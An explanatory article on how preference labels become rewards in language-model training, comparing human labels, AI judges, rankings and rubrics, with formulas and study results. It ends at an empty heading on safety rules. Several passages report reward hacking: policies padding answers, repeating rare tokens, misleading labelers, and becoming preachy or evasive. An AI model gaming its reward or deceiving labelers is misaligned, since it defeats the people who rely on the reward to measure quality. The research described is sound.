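# Replacing human preference labels with agent rankings and AI judges in reinforcement learning

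## How preference labels become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and fits a second model to predict those choices. The predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers and an algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. ChatGPT made the method famous, but its early applications were often in control problems (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

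Developers turned to people's choices between answers because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often train on the result of that check. For advice and explanations, which have no such check, the method relies on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, usually with far less effort than writing a good one takes.

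Several groups of researchers want to replace the human choices with judgments from another AI model, rankings of the model's own answers, or contests against other models. Readers need to know the standard pipeline to understand their arguments.

### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes a sample prompt that asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The paper's training method became the foundation for later work. The model being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. By this stage, developers have already trained it to imitate example answers. Suppose it produces two answers to the career question. Answer A lists five concrete steps, answer B lists three and pads the rest with encouragement,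 and a labeler picks A.

That recorded choice is a human preference label. It carries no grade. Both answers may be bad, and the label would look the same.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeler could produce many labels after reading a prompt once. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. Two trained labelers who saw the same pair disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

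The reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped out, so that it gives a prompt and an answer a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, a label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and changes the scores little. A label for B gives a loss of 1.31 and pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as strongly.

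The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to the score of every answer to the career question changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. Giving each answer a single score also puts all the answers in one order, so no set of scores can fit a group of raters that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect such cycles when a developer pools many people's choices, even if each person is consistent.

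### Training on the score

From here on the labelers are out of the loop. The policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The score is not quite the whole reward, because developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

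reward = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

The two π terms are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the answer. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The constant β scales the penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer that is now ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points.

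The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model had data on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models in which people picked the best of four answers, already used it. Most RLHF systems still do in 2026, according to Lambert. Some recent training for reasoning leaves it out. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, does so to encourage exploration. Omitting the penalty is probably less risky where a program can check the final answer than where a learned model has to predict human preferences.

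### Group-relative training

A reward of 0.8 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets on that prompt. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), used an additional network to estimate this, and in practice such a network is about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. Each answer then receives a group-relative advantage:

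advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, but the algorithm limits how far one update can go.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers and each receives a reward of 0 or 1. If only one answer receives a 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so that answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or 2.65. If six answers receive a 1, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each of the six has an advantage of only 0.58.

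| Answers rewarded, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on q, the fraction of answers that earn the reward. A rewarded answer's advantage is √((1 − q)/q), so the same reward of 1 moves the policy harder when it is rare. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, so a single rewarded answer among the 64 would get an advantage of 7.94.

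When all eight answers earn the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation or setting a minimum for it, and the prompt then contributes only through any drift penalty. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the group size and the convention for the standard deviation. For example, dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance changes the 2.65 to 2.47.

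The division causes more trouble when the rewards are scores from a model. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, therefore produces a full-sized update. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the rewards barely vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which reduces the two advantages in the earlier worked example to 0.875 and 0.25. But it also gives less weight to hard prompts where only one answer in many succeeds, and the model may learn the most from those.

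Subtracting the mean, however, suits reward models well. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, and the subtraction keeps those differences and removes everything else.

### What "fixed" means

Critics of the standard pipeline often object that its preference labels are fixed, meaning that people compare one batch of answers from the starting model or its predecessors, and nobody labels what the policy produces later. This describes InstructGPT fairly well, since most of its comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, though some came from models that had.

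The policy changes during training, but the preference labels still compare answers written before those changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls. Even unlimited labels on the old answers would not be enough to fix this. A reward model cannot reproduce human judgment exactly, so training finds the best fit to the old answers, which is generally not the best fit to the new ones.

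Critics sometimes overstate how much is fixed. The reward model can be updated even when the labels stay the same. Ackermann and colleagues retrain theirs at intervals on the old labels, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce, and they get a better policy without new labels. Labels can also be collected during training, as they were in one version of the 2019 experiments. Published accounts of Llama 2 and the early Claude models, which Lambert cites, describe several rounds of RLHF. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving towards updating the reward model and the policy together. Collecting labels only once is a budget decision, because people are slow and expensive, and a training run produces answers much faster than they can read them.

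### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what its designers wanted it to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from university admissions. Universities get higher ratings for being selective, so some raise their ratings by rejecting their most qualified applicants, the students they should most want.

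In language models, the equivalent is often a long, confident answer that scores well but helps no more than a short one. Some policies have also learned to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that, if policies may choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same average reward. The theorem is of limited practical use because it applies to nearly every reward anyone would use and doesn't show how much damage a given training run will do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more usable test, based on whether training on the measured reward left the policy worse, by the true standard, than some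 base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the starting model. The test is lenient, because a policy would pass if its score rose sharply while its answers got no better.

### Three separate choices

Proposals to replace human labels tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to attribute a good or bad result to any one change. Separating three choices makes this easier.

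Preference labels can come from people or from AI judges, which are language models that developers have prompted or trained to assess answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that human labelling is expensive but AI judges have biases, such as favoring their own output or the answer in a particular position.

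Verdicts also differ in form. A judge can give a pointwise score, such as a number from 1 to 5, to one answer seen alone. It can make a pairwise comparison, naming the better of two answers, or it can rank a whole set. The form a developer collects may differ from the form used in training. Some early projects asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer they preferred.

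The last is what the judge measures an answer against. This may be a scale, with or without a written list of criteria (a rubric). It may also be the other answers that the same policy gave to the same prompt (the answer's siblings), or opponents' answers.

The choice of judge is largely independent of how its verdicts become a reward. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, an answer's reward is its win rate, the share of other answers to the same prompt that it beats. The calculation is the same whether the verdicts come from a person, a model trained on human comparisons, or a prompted language model. Whether comparisons work better than scores is therefore a separate question from whether an AI is reliable enough to make them.

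When the standard pipeline uses GRPO, the preference signal changes form twice. People compare answers to the same prompt, the reward model converts the comparisons into pointwise scores, and GRPO converts the scores back into each answer's standing relative to the others. Swamy and colleagues regard the middle step as a detour, but it allows a limited set of human choices to be used to score any number of new answers without anyone reading them.

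There are now four competing views on what should supply the reward. Defenders of human labels hold that people's choices are the most direct evidence of what people want, and that outdated labels should be replaced with new ones. Advocates of AI judges would have a language model label or score answers as the policy produces them, at a fraction of the cost of human labeling. Proponents of tournaments would compare the policy's answers to the same prompt and compute each answer's reward from its rank. Others would train the policy against a pool of other models or its own earlier versions and reward it for winning.

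## The case for keeping human labels

Defenders of human labels argue that the goal of training is a model whose answers people prefer. A person's choice between two answers is a direct observation of that preference, while an AI judge's verdict is a prediction of it. If a judge and an informed group of people disagree about which answer people prefer, the judge is wrong by definition. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI currently "bottoms out in human judgement". Even researchers who find AI labels better value accept people as the standard. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) checked the AI judge in their study against two human annotators.

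The argument for keeping human labels is strongest for tone, taste and values. On a question of fact, most of the raters can be wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that labelers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to match their intent. Trained models can also learn to mislead labelers.

People and models also make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was correct 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60.

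A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy will reward them, no matter how many verdicts the developer collects. Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels. But a correlation of 0.41 is still substantial, and the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left people plenty of errors to correct. The questions also had reference answers, so most were not matters of preference.

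Human raters can easily lose their independence when they see a model's answers. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, but it suggests that developers should be wary of giving their labelers an AI assistant.

The remaining argument for human labels is accountability. A developer can report who labeled the data, and outsiders can object that 40 contractors do not represent the public. Nobody can list the people whose values an AI judge picked up in its own training. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat buying human labels as a decision about whose preferences the training data will represent accurately. They prove that a developer who maximizes average accuracy can leave one group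 badly represented even when the budget would have covered every group's needs, so somebody has to decide how much each group counts.

The standard pipeline provides only part of this accountability, because labelers answer for their own choices but not for the scores the reward model produces after training on them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes the reward model as an intermediary that can score any output from comparatively little human feedback.

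### Cost

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project spent on crowdworkers. Their AI-labeled comparisons cost one or two cents each, including the cost of generating the conversation. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-labeled helpfulness comparisons.

They trained three small open models on human labels and on AI labels at matched budgets, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Human labels never outperformed AI labels at equal cost. Most of the benefit from AI labels came within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more on them didn't help. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Spending more on human labels kept improving the models. At $13,000,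 human labels beat the best AI-labeled result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but they never matched it on summarization.

Human labels had a higher ceiling on helpfulness, which gives some support for keeping them, although the lower ceiling for AI labels may be due to the single small model that wrote all the synthetic answers. The win rates also came from an AI judge, which could favor models trained on another AI's choices.

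Human labels are not always good. One popular dataset of human preferences infers them from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made every model worse. Training on a dataset whose annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines worked much better.

### Disagreement among annotators

The two annotators in the same study, both of them authors, agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summarization comparisons. Chance agreement would be 50%. With only 50 comparisons per task, each figure could be off by more than ten points, but an earlier Anthropic dataset had an agreement rate of 63%, close to the summarization figure.

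More labels will average out the disagreement among raters that comes from carelessness, but not the disagreement that comes from real differences in what people want. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three answers in which two thirds of the pooled choices favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. Three raters would produce exactly this pattern if they ranked the answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

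Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. Going round the cycle, the three gaps should therefore add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores, taken in a circle, always add up to zero:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

A reward model does best here by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50% for every pair, which discards all of the raters' preferences.

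Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The second comes from cycles in the preferences, and it tends to grow with detail because the model separates answers that a cruder one would group together. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

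This is a stronger argument against combining many people's preferences into one score than against asking people for them. A single AI judge may be more consistent, but the people whose preferences it predicts will still disagree.

### Choices that hide their strength

A forced choice between two answers produces the same label whether the labeler found one far better or could hardly tell them apart. Knowing how strong the preference is would help rank answers that nobody has compared directly. If a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. Standard training can estimate strength only indirectly, from how consistently people choose in similar cases.

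Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover strength from clues such as how fast the person answered. Fast answers tend to indicate strong preferences, but some people are fast at everything. The method therefore sorts comparisons by strength only within a group where the clue means roughly the same thing, such as the comparisons of one annotator. It then trains the reward model to reproduce that order in its score gaps, with a dummy item of gap zero at the bottom so that the chosen answer should always score higher. The probability of an order is a product, with one factor for each comparison:

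exp(its gap) / sum of exp(gap) over the items not yet placed, including the dummy

Suppose a labeler had one strong and one weak preference. If the reward model gives the strong one a gap of 1.7 and the weak one a gap of 0.5, the observed order has a probability of 42%. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 17%, so training pushes the model towards the first arrangement. Bradley–Terry training would rate the two arrangements equally. With only one comparison in the group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

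On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched standard training with 61–83% of the data. The results on real data were much weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those marks raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points (p = 0.414). Using response times worked poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included writing justifications.

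Agreement among the four people who had labeled each pair did help, adding 3.0 points, but a developer who buys one label per pair would have to pay for several to use it. Nobody has yet shown that it improves a language model trained on the resulting reward. Cheaper ways of recovering preference strength have so far not worked on real labels.

### Labels that no longer fit the policy

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against a fixed reward model. Paying people to grade every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those choices. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and plotted the proxy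 and gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then flattened and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy. It picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. Quality peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the best-of-n peak.

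Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could be optimized further against them before its quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Larger and smaller policies peaked in quality at almost the same distance from their starting points. The drift penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

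Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to the policy's move towards answers unlike those in the training pairs. Simple noise in the labels would not produce it. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, half of every gain in the score would be real and quality would never drop.

An AI model supplied all the labels in the experiment, so the reward model's failure is not evidence against human labelers. A developer who replaced people with an AI, collected its labels once and trained on them would have the same problem.

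Gao and colleagues also calculated how much fresh labels should help. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final quality. They assumed that β and the other constants stay the same from round to round, and they did not test the prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent it. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality.

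Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a fixed set of labels can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, drifting further from the starting model does not increase the achievable gain and risks overoptimization. Extra labels are a poor remedy because the limit on gain depends on log M, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted the experiments, even with enough added noise to change a third of the labels. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance, so it does not limit what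 fresh labels can achieve.

### Sending only some comparisons to people

If human labels are expensive but sometimes better, a developer might buy them only where the AI is likely to be wrong. The best-known example is *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. The method kept GPT-4o's label where the reward model strongly agreed with it and flipped the label, without human review, where the reward model strongly disagreed. People labeled pairs from the uncertain range in between, and the cycle repeated. With human labels for 6% of the pairs in a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, reported agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Having people label randomly chosen pairs instead helped little. Policies trained on RLTHF's data outperformed policies trained on the full set of human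 labels.

Xu and colleagues created their reference labels by training a reward model on the original human labels and flipping every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in this dataset and 20% in a second one, on summarization. They treated the edited labels as the human ground truth, so their method recovered a version of human preference that a reward model had already edited, and it also used a reward model to find the errors.

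| Labels used for training | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Edited human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Mixed scheme | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The win rates are against the same model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. The original human labels barely beat GPT-4o's. The editing may well have removed mistakes, but it may also have removed minority opinions, and the win rates do not distinguish between the two.

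Ding and colleagues' method estimates how badly a model predicts each person's choices, then buys the label with the largest benefit, giving extra weight to benefits for a priority group and for people whom the model predicts poorly. Buying labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. However, these training runs used synthetic personas, and real people are probably less predictable.

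Other results are less encouraging. Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and AI data at a fixed budget of $13,000, without targeting the human labels at particular examples, and almost always did worse than with the better source alone. Shi and colleagues collected both human and AI answers, then tried to choose between them. Perfect choices would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

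Schemes that mix human and AI labels depend on knowing where the AI is wrong, and an AI's confidence predicts its errors poorly. The study with real raters and independent reference answers found almost no benefit on average, so the 6% figure is probably too optimistic for most uses.

### Where people remain

People may still supply some of the judge's training data even when policy training no longer uses their pairwise labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) reports that in the first system to use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human labels.

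People also write the rubric or principles. For summaries, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of six qualities, starting with whether the summary captures the essence of the post, and told it to give more weight to those near the top. A few sentences like these can affect every label in the dataset, so whoever writes them has far more influence than any single labeler.

Calibration, or checking and correcting a judge against human verdicts, needs relatively few labels. Xu and colleagues ask users about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those that look easy, and advise rewriting the criteria if the users disagree with the AI. Ding and colleagues use the human labels they collect to correct bias in the AI labels for the remaining comparisons. The correction made little difference on average but helped the personas the model had predicted worst.

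The case for human labels is strongest in final testing. If AI judges label both the training data and the test data, any error the two judges share will look like progress. Yet researchers often use a model for final testing too. Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge to test each of their models on 2,048 prompts, and had people check that judge on 50 comparisons per task.

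## The case for AI judges as labellers and scorers

Advocates of AI judges mostly accept people's preferences as the standard. They argue that a language model can apply that standard to far more answers than people could read, including answers the policy has just written. The standard pipeline already uses a model to supply the reward. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) adds that a short list of principles that anyone can read makes training more open, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize what they jointly reward.

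AI feedback started with pairwise labels, and Lambert describes how developers later extended it to scoring answers against rubrics.

### Labels from written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harmfulness. They started with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human labels, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In each of four rounds per prompt, the model criticized its answer using one of 16 written principles, then rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

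The resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave both to a separate judge, as options A and B, along with a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to the letters A and B as the label, instead of a bare choice. They then trained one reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, and the rest of the pipeline was standard.

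Probabilities preserve some of the information about strength of preference that a forced choice discards. A label of 60% for A moves the reward model towards a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, while a label of 99% moves it towards 4.60. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning usually led it to pick one answer with a probability close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted those labels to between 40% and 60%. Without the restriction, the policies learned to give more extreme answers.

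Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models rated the policy trained on AI labels as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But the AI labels and the human labels came from different instructions. In the final test, the crowdworkers had to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who made the older human labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Human labelers given the newer instructions might have done just as well as the AI.

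A developer can rewrite a principle and have an AI judge relabel every pair much faster than people could. When Bai and colleagues trained policies for too long, the policies became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a more even comparison at Google. They used three existing datasets of human preferences, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy with each reward model.

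To produce a label, the judge first wrote an explanation of which answer was better, and the researchers then read off the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They repeated this with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results. The large model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so for 56%. Lee and colleagues estimated the cost at about six cents a label, less than a tenth of the price of a human label.

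Human raters did the final testing. Three assessed each item, for about 18,000 ratings in total. The figures in brackets are estimates of the win rates had the answers been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

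In the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of answers harmless when the policy was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. This is the best direct evidence that AI labels can replace human ones, although longer summaries seem to account for more than half of the gain on summarization.

The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on human labels more accurately predicted human choices outside their training data. They were right on 79.3% of summary pairs, against 74.2% for the model trained on AI labels, and on 76.0% of helpfulness pairs, against 67.8%. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels from different prompts, and the one that predicted human choices less accurately produced the better policy. A reward model's accuracy on human choices is evidently a rough guide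 to how well it trains a policy.

Newer, cost-matched experiments by Banerjee and colleagues are less favorable to AI labels, since human labels overtook them on helpfulness at large budgets. But Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge for the final test, while Lee and colleagues used human evaluators.

### The judge's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. During training, they asked a judge to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 and used the rating as the reward. They took an average over the judge's probabilities for each number:

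s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%. The score is the weighted average, 7.1, which becomes about 0.36 on a linear scale from −1 to 1. Averaging can give different rewards to two answers that would both get a 7 if the judge had to name one number.

The judge scores each answer as the policy produces it, so training doesn't rely on a reward model to score answers unlike those it was trained on. But a large model must run on every training answer. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge.

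Raters preferred summaries from the model trained with direct scoring to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same small judge instead labeled pairs to train a separate reward model, they preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. When the two methods were compared with each other, direct scoring won 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, direct scoring beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was also the judge.

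### The stronger-teacher objection

Developers using AI feedback commonly fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the reported benefit might come from using GPT-4 at all, in which case fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers would work just as well.

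To test this, they fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of a set of user prompts, then trained them with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. This beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than ten percentage points of win rate. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial answers, training on its preferences added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The same judge did the final evaluation with the same prompt, which should have favored the policies trained on its preferences.

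Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training can only reinforce answers that the student already produces, and very few of those are as good as the teacher's.

They also question whether comparisons suit AI labelers. Comparing two answers takes people less effort than writing one, but it can take a language model more compute, because the model has to read both answers first.

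Sharma and colleagues did not test human labels, so their result does not contradict the finding that human and AI labels performed about equally well. It does suggest that PaLM 2 Large might have helped the small policy as much by writing summaries as by judging them. Copying a stronger teacher cannot explain the gain on helpful dialogue when the judge and the starting policy were the same model. A laboratory training its most capable model also has no stronger teacher to copy. The objection is therefore strongest when small models learn from large ones, as they do in most published experiments on AI feedback.

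### A rubric for each prompt

A judge told to rate an answer from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, usually from a reference answer. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the dose in the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric's seven items include the formula, the safe dose and the reason for it.

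In one version of the method, the judge checks each item separately and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that does the arithmetic well but advises the full 780, five times the recommended dose, could still earn up to 2.7 points, a reward of 0.51. Group-relative training would make that answer more likely whenever the other answers in its group averaged less than 0.51.

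In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, perhaps because the judge can penalize a serious error by more than a fixed weight would allow.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared AI-written rubrics with human ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

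| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one did only 0.3 points better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric, though Gunjal and colleagues call this a significant advantage for rubrics. Much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

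The same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers in both training and testing, so the policies may partly have learned to match its preferences. Reassuringly, training with rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's score alone.

The details of the rubric mattered less than its breadth. Keeping only the essential items lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance categories instead raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls changed nothing. A generic rubric applied to every prompt did worse than prompt-specific ones. Rubrics helped small judges most, which is useful when a judge has to score every training answer.

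A rubric whose only item is "matches the known answer" is the same as an automatic check, so developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematics training in which rubrics penalize faulty reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

### Grading against written safety rules

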